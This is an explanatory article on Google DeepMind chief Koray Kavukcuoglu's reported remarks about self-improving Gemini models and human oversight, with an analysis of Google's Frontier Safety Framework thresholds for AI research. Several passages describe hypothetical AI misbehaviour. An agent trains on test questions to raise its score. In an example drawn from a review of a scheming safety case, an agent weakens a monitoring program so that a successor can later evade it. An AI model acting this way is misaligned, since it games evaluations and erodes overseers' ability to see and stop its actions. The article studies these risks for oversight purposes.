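# Koray Kavukcuoglu on human oversight of self-improving Gemini models (November 2026)

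## What Kavukcuoglu said, and what the words mean

Koray Kavukcuoglu is the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November 2026, he credited much of Gemini's recent progress to AI systems that help build their own successors. He said that Google's first priority was to be at the frontier, among the most capable AI models of the time, but that it would never completely give up human oversight. The remark about oversight is a public commitment from the person who runs this work. How far it commits Google depends on the meaning of "self-improvement" and "oversight", which people use loosely, and on his exact wording, which other outlets mostly paraphrased.

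### Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini 4 models

Kavukcuoglu had held the post for less than four months. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would hand over the daily running of the laboratory. Pichai and Hassabis described the new roles in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of DeepMind, in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app and the developer tools. He remained Google's chief AI architect. He reports to Pichai and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, does not have Hassabis's former title of chief executive.

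Kavukcuoglu came to the job as a researcher. According to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, he was born in Turkey and studied at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In 13 years at DeepMind, he started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, and on WaveNet, which generates speech.

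When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several top researchers, including one of Gemini's co-leads, had left for competing labs, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In early September, he conceded that Google's models were "a little bit below the frontier", according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, a technology news site.

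Google then released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days. Argon became generally available on 13 October, according to Google's (2026) changelog, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Carbon and Hydrogen came out between them. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, written for the Taiwanese news site Yam News, 羅 (2026) described Carbon as the model for difficult tasks that need long reasoning, Hydrogen as the fast model for everyday work, and Neon as a compromise between ability and cost. Kavukcuoglu was explaining the quality and pace of these releases in the interview.

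### Self-improvement, partial and complete

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, lists some of the work involved: designing a model's architecture, tuning its settings, generating training data and debugging. An AI that does one of these jobs well makes the next model better or cheaper. The process becomes recursive when the next model is also better at these jobs, and so can do more to improve the model after it.

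The process can be partial or complete. In the partial version, researchers might choose the goals, pick which ideas to pursue and judge whether results are sound, while AI does a growing share of the other work. In the complete version, a system could develop successive generations of models without depending on people at any point.

The difference matters because human work limits how short each cycle of a partial loop can be. Suppose building a new model takes $h$ weeks of human work and $a$ weeks of work that AI can take over, one after the other. If AI does its part $s$ times as fast as people did, the cycle takes $h + a/s$ weeks. With four weeks of human work and six weeks of work that AI takes over, a tenfold speed-up shortens the cycle from ten weeks to 4.6, and even an infinitely fast AI could not bring it below four. As the AI gets faster, people reading, deciding and checking take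 up a larger share of the cycle. Some of that human work is oversight and some is ordinary research, and a company in a hurry has a reason to cut both.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, which has caused some of the confusion about the interview. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applied it to models that keep learning after their training has ended, which is a different idea. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* defined it as AI that automatically creates better versions of itself, which sounds like the complete form. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) described it as techniques that let AI systems contribute to later versions of themselves, which would include an AI that only fixes bugs in training code.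 Readers who see the term in a headline can't tell which meaning the speaker intended.

### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A company can arrange this in at least three ways: people can approve each step, supervise and intervene when something looks wrong, or set the goals and review the results.

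An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Suppose an agent's task is to find a better way to train the next Gemini, and it can run 400 small experiments in a night.

If people approve each step, a researcher reads every proposed experiment and the agent waits for approval. This gives people the tightest control, but the agent can work only as fast as the researcher reads. With 400 requests in the queue, the researcher may soon start approving them out of habit.

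Under supervision, the agent acts without asking first. A person watches what it does, perhaps with a monitoring program that raises an alarm, and can halt the work. Supervision can keep pace with a fast agent if somebody recognises a bad step in time and the stop works.

In the loosest arrangement, a researcher sets the goal in the evening and reads the results in the morning, and nobody watches in between. If the agent raised its score by training on the test questions, the researcher would learn this only from the agent's report or a separate check.

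People would ordinarily call all of these human oversight, but the number of decisions that reach a person in the example falls from 400 to the few that trigger alarms, and then to two.

Oversight is also different from labour. A laboratory could hand all of its research work to agents and still have people who follow that work closely and can stop it. Another could leave most of the work to its engineers and hardly check what the agents add. The share of the work that AI does is therefore not enough to determine whether people still control it.

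### The remarks, one by one

Outlets in several countries summarised the interview within two days. They drew on the same *Financial Times* article, directly or through news aggregators, so their agreement is evidence of what the newspaper printed but does not independently confirm what Kavukcuoglu said. Two of his remarks appear in quotation marks, both in Faisal's report, and the others are paraphrased.

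The reports paraphrase the credit Kavukcuoglu gave to self-improvement. Faisal and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) both have him calling it a major factor in the quality gains and the faster launches, while Faridi's version is "a significant factor". Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), which the Swedish site labels as written by AI and reviewed by a person, reproduces the newspaper's stronger headline, in which the recent leap "is from self-improvement", as if nothing else had contributed. According to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese report, Kavukcuoglu also credited Google's long practice of making its own chips, data centres, models, software and products.

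The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is apparently the newspaper's. Faisal notes that the interview contains no direct quotation in which Kavukcuoglu uses it. This matters little, because Kavukcuoglu clearly talks about the subject. Techkoll found self-improvement among the listed topics of a podcast he had recorded for DeepMind earlier in November. But the public doesn't have his own words on how AI's help led to better models, which might have shown whether he meant a self-reinforcing loop or simply very good tools for programmers.

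Even the modest form of the claim calls for some caution, partly because Google gains from it. Efrati reported that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending. The speed of the releases is also weak evidence. Variants of one model family may share much of their training, so four launches in 36 days need not mean four rounds of research. Hassabis was already telling staff of good progress on Gemini 4 in August, when an earlier model was running late, so some of the autumn's pace may have been delayed work reaching the public. Kavukcuoglu could still be right, and he is in a better position than almost anyone to know what sped the work up.

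The remark about oversight is also a paraphrase, and small differences in wording change its meaning. In Faisal's version, Google would "never completely give up human oversight of the process". The Taiwanese and Chinese reports also say that Google would not completely withdraw or give up oversight. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), the company "does not intend to completely abandon human supervision" while it develops its systems. That describes a present intention, which the company could change without breaking a promise. The News International omitted "completely" and wrote that Google would maintain human oversight, which sounds firmer than the other accounts. Since "completely" or its equivalent appears in both English and Chinese reports, it very probably comes from the original article. The reports do not establish whether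 Kavukcuoglu or the newspaper chose the word.

Kavukcuoglu's reason for keeping oversight is also reported in paraphrase. Faisal writes that the laboratory is wary of losing control of a rogue superintelligence, and in the Chinese report the aim is to prevent AI far more capable than people from getting out of control. Such an AI is usually called a superintelligence, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. A superintelligence would be harder to oversee than anything Google now has. It could produce research that its overseers cannot follow, and their approval of each step would then be a formality. Addressing this concern therefore requires oversight that still works when the overseers understand less than the system does, and keeping people in their present roles would not guarantee that.

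Faisal's two quotations both concern competition. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero", a term from software engineering, where teams often number tasks by urgency, starting at zero. How that ranking affects decisions about safety is a separate question. He then added, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier." He had made a similar but less ambitious forecast in September, when, by TechFeed's account, he was 100% certain that Google would be at the frontier and said that nothing else mattered.

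Kavukcuoglu's last remark is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for DeepMind means an AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The reports paraphrase him as naming AGI the long-term goal, and the Taiwanese and Chinese accounts say the goal is to reach it first. The Chinese report and The News International add that the term has no settled definition. That makes it hard to say when Google would have reached AGI, or how close to AGI the promise of oversight would have to hold.

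### What "never completely" leaves open

As reported, Kavukcuoglu was speaking about Google's own conduct. The accounts of the interview contain no call for other companies to keep people in the process, and no proposal for a law or shared standard. His stated worry extends beyond Google. If a superintelligence escaped human control at another company, the harm would spread beyond that company, and Google's oversight of Gemini would do nothing to prevent it. Google's promise can therefore remove at most one source of the danger. But the reports mention no conditions on it, such as rivals keeping their own oversight.

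The qualifier "completely" matters more. A promise never to give up oversight completely excludes only a state in which nobody can see, judge or stop what the AI does. Google could begin with researchers who approve each experiment, move to supervision by a small team, and end with a committee that reads a summary of results every few months, all without breaking its word. In the example of the 400 experiments, the number of human decisions could fall by more than 99% under the same promise.

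This may be an unfair way to read a remark in an interview. Executives speak less precisely than contracts are written, and the reporter may have shortened a longer, more careful answer to half a sentence. Kavukcuoglu may well intend far more oversight than his words require. His promise does rule out a development process that nobody at Google could stop, and "never" extends it to future systems, when Google may have to give up the most to maintain oversight. But most of the practical disagreement about automated AI research is about the middle of the scale, where people differ over how much humans should check and at which points, and the remark doesn't cover either question.

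The reports of the interview do not describe what form the oversight takes, at what stage of development it happens, who carries it out, or whether it covers models that only Google's own staff use. They also give no figure for how much self-improvement contributed to Gemini's gains. Radar Digital notes that Google has not disclosed how much of the improvement comes from automated research. Google could in principle estimate this, for instance by giving two teams the same computing power and the same problem and letting only one of them use agents. The reports also do not mention any condition for stopping, such as a test result or an incident that would lead Google to halt the process. Without one, outsiders may know that somebody has the power to stop Gemini's development but not when that person would use it.

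Some viral posts soon exaggerated the interview, claiming that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a fact-check that compared eight such claims about the interview with the newspaper's text and found that only three were accurate, though he does not name the fact-checker or list the three. The word "cracked" suggests a complete loop, in which a system improves itself from one generation to the next without people. Kavukcuoglu credited AI with a major part in work that people still direct. Ten days before the interview appeared, he had said on DeepMind's podcast that the laboratory was still far from a complete loop.

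## How much of Gemini's development AI does, and where people act

### What Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast

In *Is Gemini our path to AGI?*, a podcast episode that DeepMind published on 19 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini and use it to run experiments. He added that the complete self-improvement loop is still far off. Schock (2026) reports in *Deepmind: KI-Agenten forschen an Gemini mit* that the agents plan these experiments and evaluate the results themselves. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, they also manage the budgets.

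An agent with its own compute budget has more freedom than one that only suggests experiments. A researcher must find computing time for a suggested experiment and will turn it down if it looks like a waste, but an agent with a budget makes that choice itself until the budget runs out. How much this matters depends on the size of the budget, which, as Radar Digital notes, Google has not disclosed. One per cent of the compute would amount to a trial, while half would let agents choose a large part of the laboratory's research.

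The accounts of the episode also differ on what the compute is for. Faisal's article on the interview says it is used to train the next generation, which could include the large training run that produces the finished model. Radar Digital describes it as part of the resources for developing the next generations. Every account connects the agents with experiments and none with the final run, so it is more likely that the compute excludes that run. All of these accounts are secondhand. Schock, who wrote his article with AI tools, worked from a summary in The Decoder and had not watched the recording.

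Kavukcuoglu also said there would never be a benchmark for AGI. According to Schock, he expects AGI to begin when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, much as they do with colleagues. DeepMind's researchers already do this to some extent, since they now let agents decide which experiments get computing time.

### From choosing a direction to releasing a model

According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu described each Gemini generation as a one-off that people build by hand, while other teams are already working on its successors. An agent therefore has no fixed procedure to repeat. The work still has recognisable steps, although researchers often return to earlier ones, and AI's role varies greatly from step to step.

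People choose the direction, according to Faisal's summary of the podcast. In one such decision discussed in the episode, DeepMind is moving from separate teams for projects such as nuclear fusion and AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, towards one general approach for science and products. It is unclear from the accounts whether agents influence such choices. They could do so considerably without making any decision themselves. For example, if agents found and tested all five ideas on a manager's shortlist, they would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

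DeepMind's agents help propose experiments and plan some of them. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small model with one change, such as a different mixture of data, and compare it with an otherwise identical model. Faisal points out that the podcast left open which experiments the agents may run, which approvals they still need and how often people review their work. Those details would show whether a researcher approves each experiment, supervises a stream of them or only reads the results.

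Writing code is the step for which Google has published figures, and AI's share of it is large.

Managers divide the total compute between teams and projects, and agents appear to divide only the portion that people give them. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Fortune in August said that when something at Google performs badly, the usual answer is a big reorganisation with "a reallocation of compute and priorities". It is unclear who sets the agents' portion, whether an agent can ask for more, and whether it can take computing time from a colleague's experiment.

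Agents also run experiments by starting the jobs, watching for crashes and restarting what fails. Schock cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that agents already handle parts of model training under human supervision. The accounts give no figures for how many agents each engineer watches, so the supervision could be close or very thin.

Interpreting the results is riskier to hand over, because a wrong conclusion can end up in the design of the next model. Suppose an agent tests 400 changes, none of which does any good, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The agent will find about 20 improvements that don't exist. If the agent or a researcher repeated the promising tests, they would expose most of these errors. DeepMind's agents evaluate their own experiments, and the public accounts do not describe how people check those evaluations.

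The large training run comes next. It uses far more compute than any single experiment, and a laboratory cannot easily repeat it if something goes wrong. None of the accounts describes how the run is approved, but it is a fairly safe inference that people at DeepMind make the decision. This is also a good point for human oversight, because a careful review before the run might take a few days in a project that lasts months, whereas approving every small experiment would slow the agents down all year.

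The most visible decision people make is whether to release a model. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported on 1 October that Google had given the model to trusted cyber defenders first, without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, and had said that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. General availability followed 12 days later. Google also published a long safety report covering its own tests and some by outside organisations. People clearly decide about access at this step, but the decision comes too late to affect how agents helped to build the model.

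### What the code figures measure

The figures on code come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as reported by The News International. AI creates over 75% of the laboratory's production code, meaning code in regular use rather than trial scripts. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

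The 75% figure measures the amount of code, while the 91% figure counts changes. A change is a set of edits that engineers add to a shared program, and it can be one line or several thousand. The meaning of "heavy" is also uncertain. The News International describes it as "nearly 75% AI involvement", which may mean that a change counts once AI has produced about three-quarters of it. Faisal refers only to heavy AI input. Under either description, a change could count even if an engineer wrote the quarter that was hardest to get right.

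The 91% and 88% figures are compatible because AI can write most of a change while a person keeps correcting it. If both figures describe the same set of September changes, at least 79% of those changes (91 plus 88, minus 100) had heavy AI involvement and also needed repeated human input. At most 12% went through with little or no help from people.

The share of code that AI writes rose from 44% to 91% in five months, which shows how quickly engineers changed their way of working. That share can't rise much further, so the 88% figure will be more informative from now on. If it fell to 50%, agents would be finishing half of all changes with little help, which would be a bigger shift for oversight than AI writing another few percent of the code.

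The 88% is also weaker evidence of oversight than it may seem, because an engineer who answers an agent's questions, or tells it that the program still crashes, is helping it finish the job. The engineer may notice a dangerous edit while doing so, but isn't necessarily looking for one. Such help will become less common as the agents improve, even if nobody decides to reduce oversight. That would leave only the checks that Google requires whether or not the agent needs help. Google summarised the position in one of its findings: "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved." The finding describes how people worked in 2026 and does not commit Google to keeping them involved.

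### Why a faster part need not mean a faster whole

Google has given one precise example of AI improving Gemini's development. AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind coding agent that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and builds on the best ones. Faisal writes that in 2025 it made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut overall training time by about 1%.

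The two numbers imply that the component took about 5% of the training time. A component that runs 1.23 times as fast needs $1/1.23$, or about 81%, of its former time, so it saves 19%. If it took a share $p$ of the training time, the total saving is $0.19p$, which equals 1% when $p$ is about 5%. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the component's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

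The same limit applies to research as a whole, as it did to the ten-week cycle of human and AI work. If $p$ now stands for the share of the total work that AI speeds up, and $s$ for the factor by which it does so, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As a hypothetical example, suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time needed to build a model and becomes five times faster. The whole process then takes $0.6+0.4/5=0.68$ of the former time, which makes it about 1.5 times faster.

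Coding may well have sped up by much less than a factor of five, given how often people still step in. For example, an engineer might need five hours to write a change by hand. An agent could draft it in minutes, but if the engineer then spends an hour on each of three rounds of reading and correction, the change still takes about three hours. AI wrote nearly every line, but the work went only 1.7 times as fast. If all coding sped up by that factor, and coding were again 40% of the work, development as a whole would be about 1.2 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore report that AI writes almost all its code, yet develop new models only modestly faster.

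The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, which is an important weakness. When code takes less time to write, researchers may use the time they save to test more ideas. The next model would then arrive on the usual date but be better, and a measure of speed alone would not show the gain. Agents can also work on many experiments at once, including at night and at weekends. Compute limits this, because two experiments can't use the same chips at the same time, and faster programming doesn't shorten a training run that takes weeks on a fixed number of chips.

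If AI makes its tasks five times faster, it has to take over 62.5% of the work to double the overall speed. With coding at 40% of the work, AI would also have to do a good part of the research, including choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

### The October finding and the November interview

The biggest conflict in the evidence is between two statements from Google. In its October safety report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole research and development process rather than single parts such as coding. But in the interview published at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in Gemini's better quality and faster launches.

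Agents may have improved between the report, which accompanied Argon, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks, which followed the release of Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. But two months is a short time. If agents' efficiency doubled every three months, a hypothetical pace, they would become about 1.6 times as efficient, which would hardly turn an insignificant contribution into a major one. Schock also notes that The Decoder reported in September that Gemini 4 was in an early phase of post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of data. The initial training was therefore already over, at least for that version. If the later models share it, much of the work behind them predates the October report, and newer agents could have helped only with the final stages, perhaps with Neon most of all.

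A difference in meaning explains more, because AI can contribute a great deal to a model without making the whole process much faster. Twenty improvements the size of AlphaEvolve's, each cutting training time by 1%, would together cut it by about 18%. A researcher who saw all twenty might reasonably call AI a major factor, while a safety team looking for a doubling in the pace of research could reasonably find no significant acceleration. "Significant" has a practical use in the report, which had to assess Argon against a threshold in Google's safety rules for how far AI accelerates research. Kavukcuoglu had no such test to apply in an interview. He was also talking about quality, which can improve on the same schedule if agents let researchers try more ideas.

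Faster launches are harder to explain this way. If self-improvement did bring them forward, it must have sped up some part of the process. That could have been the last part, such as adapting one base model into several versions, while the research behind the base model took as long as before. Agents would then have shortened the time between releases but not the time between generations.

Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely when he credited self-improvement, since he gave no figure and named other causes too. Google's interests also differed on the two occasions. A finding of no significant acceleration helps keep a new model below a threshold that would call for more safeguards, while crediting self-improvement in a financial newspaper appeals to investors. These interests could have affected the wording even if both statements are true.

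Different meanings and loose attribution probably explain most of the conflict between the two statements, and newer agents explain a smaller part. The October finding deserves more weight on speed because Google made it in a formal assessment of that question. But it is older, and the code figures in the same report show how much can change in five months. If Google repeated the assessment for Neon and gave the acceleration as a number, outsiders could see whether the November claim describes a real change in pace.

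## The capability thresholds that trigger human review

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets rules for when people at the company must review a powerful model before they use or release it. It lists abilities that could make a model severely dangerous and describes how staff test for them and decide what to do. The current edition, version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026 and is the fourth in 23 months. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DeepMind still listed it as the newest edition in late September. Google does not appear to have replaced it since.

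The main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that DeepMind updated for that version, explains that the lower levels should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

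Three of the five critical levels concern people who misuse a model to build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale. The other two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of making better AI models. Even without misuse, a model that sped up AI research enough could, in Google's words, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

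### From an early warning to a decision

The procedure starts with staff comparing a new frontier model's abilities with each capability level before Google first releases it outside the company. They rely mainly on early warning evaluations, which are built around specific dangerous scenarios, and try to give the model the tools and computing time that later users might give it. For an updated version, they repeat the full assessment only if it is clearly more capable and the gain could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk. They may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if the body that approves releases accepts the risk.

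Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses it has not necessarily reached the critical level, but it or a successor might do so before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is and draw up a response plan, with help from outside experts "as needed". Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards, but a plan may include changing the alert threshold if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the people who receive a warning delay the next one.

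Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. Others limit what the model can do when it is used. For ML R&D, Google suggests restricting the model's access to tools, monitoring it, auditing its work and training it to follow its developers' intentions.

Staff next assess the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They consider how well the safeguards held up in tests, how widely Google will use the model, how often models have misbehaved in similar ways, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low enough. The deciding body, which Google calls the "appropriate governance function", then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. Staff may revise the safety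 case after incidents, and important revisions go back for review.

A test score therefore starts the process, but most of it depends on human judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### The levels for AI research

A model reaches ML R&D acceleration level 1 when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches ML R&D automation level 1 when, for roughly the same total cost, it could do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers whose job is to make AI more capable.

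The acceleration level depends on what people have already done with a model, so a newly trained model that nobody has used cannot have reached it, however capable it is. Reaching the level can confirm that research has sped up, but any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold below it or from tests of the model's research skills.

The automation level depends on what a model could do, whether or not Google lets it. "Any team" most naturally means whichever team one picks, so if Google had 50 such teams, a model that could replace 49 of them would still be below the level. If one fully automated team were enough, Google would reach the level much sooner. The level also depends on cost. A model that did a team's work at three times the price would fall short, but cheaper chips could later bring the same model up to the level.

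For each critical level, Google recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "2+", its own variant of RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends stronger protection for the ML R&D levels, including security level 3 for the acceleration level, which may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. A thief with such a model could develop stronger models and other dangerous abilities more quickly, leaving society less time to adapt. Google doesn't go above level 3 because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' work, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own.

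Google recommends security level 4 for models at the automation level, which may include isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres. Anyone with enough compute could use a model at this level to quickly develop far more powerful AI, and there might be no effective defence. Google accepts that protection this strong may slow innovation, and says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

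These measures mainly keep the model away from outsiders, although Google notes that they also guard against the model copying itself out. They do little to help a researcher understand what an agent is doing in an experiment it is allowed to run.

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is closer to that problem. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, such as which of its actions people log. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assessed an earlier model, described the approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as exploratory. Version 3.1 made that approach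 part of the regular procedure.

The words "cannot rule out" make this a fairly cautious test, because doubt about a model's abilities counts towards reaching the level. The consequences are milder than at a critical level, with no required safety case and no recommended security level. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal use, and add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable, such as monitoring the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts). Google can also accept the risk without showing that its safeguards are effective if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies.

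### What needs approval, and what does not

If a model has reached either of the two critical levels for ML R&D, the rules depend on what Google wants to do with it.

| Planned use | Adequate security required | Approval of the remaining risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside Google | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk internal use, such as automating ML R&D | Yes | Yes |
| Other internal use | Yes | No |
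| Further development | Yes | No |

The approval requirement for internal use is fairly new. Flynn and colleagues explain that DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments in September 2025 because models with advanced research abilities might act without direction and would probably be used to build AI. Version 3.1 refers to "high-risk" deployments instead of large ones. A small trial can therefore require approval if its purpose is dangerous enough, even if thousands of engineers could use the same model for ordinary office work without approval.

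The exemption for further development is easy to defend for misuse, since outsiders can't misuse a model they have no access to, but harder to defend when one model helps build the next. Suppose model A has reached the acceleration level and Google wants its agents to design and test parts of model B. That is a high-risk internal use of A, so someone must approve it. But the Framework doesn't require anyone to approve the remaining risk before Google starts training B using A's work, or before it continues training B after B has become much more capable. Managers may well think hard about both decisions, but under the published rules they could make them without a safety case for B.

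The exemption is a smaller gap than it first appears, because the review of A would cover part of the danger and a strict reviewer could attach conditions to how Google uses A's work in B. But three other features of the rules widen the gap.

The Framework requires approval only once a model has reached a critical or tracked level. Below those levels, Google could let agents run most of its experiments without any decision by the governance function. The Framework also does not distinguish between automating research and assisting it. The agents that Kavukcuoglu described in November look like automation, but a manager could call them tools that researchers supervise.

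The remaining difficulty is that Google sets no deadline for testing a model before staff start to use it for research, although it commits to a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. It checks versions during development, usually after a round of post-training, but may decide from general benchmarks that a full assessment is unnecessary. In the meantime, it relies on the alert thresholds. If a model has not crossed one, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level either, as it stated in its description of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

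Faster progress makes that assumption less safe. Suppose a critical level is 100 points on some scale, the alert threshold is 95, and models gain five points between assessments. A model that scores 94 triggers no alert, and its successor should reach 99 by the next assessment. If AI doubles the pace of research, the successor would reach 104, and researchers could be working with a model above the critical level before anyone has tested it. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the safety margin too small. But staff would have to notice the faster pace early, and for ML R&D that pace is what they are trying to detect.

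Damage to oversight can also begin with a model that is not yet very dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in use today could weaken DeepMind's defences and a later model could exploit the weakness. The earlier model might weaken them deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. For example, an agent might rewrite a monitoring program so that it no longer records certain commands, and an engineer might approve the change because the program runs faster. The change does no harm until a more capable successor issues those commands. A review of the successor just before its release could be too late to find the cause.

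### Does Kavukcuoglu's claim meet the acceleration level?

Kavukcuoglu's claim that self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's progress sounds close to the definition of the acceleration level. To check whether Google has reached that level, someone would have to measure how much the pace of progress has changed and show that AI caused the change.

Scores on a fixed set of tests would be a better measure than the number of launches, although they become less informative as models approach full marks. Google could also measure how much less compute it needs each year to train a model of a given ability, which would largely separate better research from the effect of buying more chips. It is unclear whether "AI progress" in the definition means Google's progress or the whole field's, and a model could speed up Google considerably while hardly changing the worldwide pace.

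The measured speed-up can depend on which past period is used as the baseline. Suppose Gemini models gained an average of 10 points a year on some fixed scale from 2023 to 2025, including 14 points in 2025, and then gained 16 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be 1.6 times as fast as the three-year average, but only about 1.14 times as fast as in 2025. Google doesn't say which period its "historical rates" cover, so both comparisons fit the definition.

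A baseline that moves forward each year is especially weak. If progress became 20% faster every year and Google always compared it with the year before, Google would never see more than a 20% rise, even though the pace would double in about four years ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). A fixed baseline from before agents did much research would avoid this problem.

The cause of the faster progress also matters. If extra chips and staff alone would have raised the gain in 2026 to 13 points, AI's help made progress only $16/13$, or about 1.23, times as fast. Google could estimate AI's effect by running the same research projects with and without agents. Kavukcuoglu's reported phrase "a major factor" does not show how large that effect was, since AI can contribute a lot without making the whole process much faster.

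Even a positive result might apply to a different model from the ones he praised. The definition covers the model that people used to speed up research, and some of the agents behind Gemini 4 presumably ran on earlier models, so Google would have to identify which model did the work. Under its rules, versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same initial training run. If an early version of Gemini 4 helped to finish a later one, that could mean that Gemini 4 as a whole reaches the level.

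If Google found that a model had reached the acceleration level, it would have to protect the weights at security level 3 or explain why other protection was adequate. Staff would have to write a safety case, and the governance function would have to accept the remaining risk before Google released the model or used it for high-risk work such as automating research. Under the Framework, only inadequate security could hold up development of the next Gemini, and Google decides what security is adequate.

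The public evidence suggests that the acceleration level had not been reached by October. In Argon's safety report, Google assessed the model against its critical and tracked levels for loss of control and also examined ML R&D risks as a whole. The wider assessment found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with a substantial rise in the pace of AI progress. The finding that people remain involved in partly automated research also suggests that Argon was below the automation level, but this evidence is weaker because people may stay involved in work that a model could already do alone. Both findings predate Neon.

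### Google as judge of its own thresholds

Google has not put a number on "substantially", which leaves it a great deal of discretion. In the example above, an executive could call a 23% rise useful but ordinary and a critic could call it substantial without either misreading the rule. A fixed number would also have drawbacks, because measures of AI progress are poor and a company could pick the one that kept it below the limit. Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate and that it is "balancing safety with innovation", which is easier with flexible rules. Still, a provisional figure with a named measure and baseline would let outsiders say exactly where they disagreed, and Google could revise it as measurement improved.

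For AI research, Google uses information about its own pace as well as tests of the model, because it does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than its own researchers to draw out the model's abilities. With cyberattacks, by contrast, attackers may later put more effort into this than the testers did. Google's staff can also see failed experiments, delays and how researchers spend their time, which a benchmark score would not show.

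That argument supports giving Google's evidence a lot of weight. It is a much weaker reason to let Google alone interpret the evidence, because the company faces extra work and possibly delay if it finds that it has reached a capability level. An outside assessor with access to the same records could use Google's knowledge without sharing its interest in the result.

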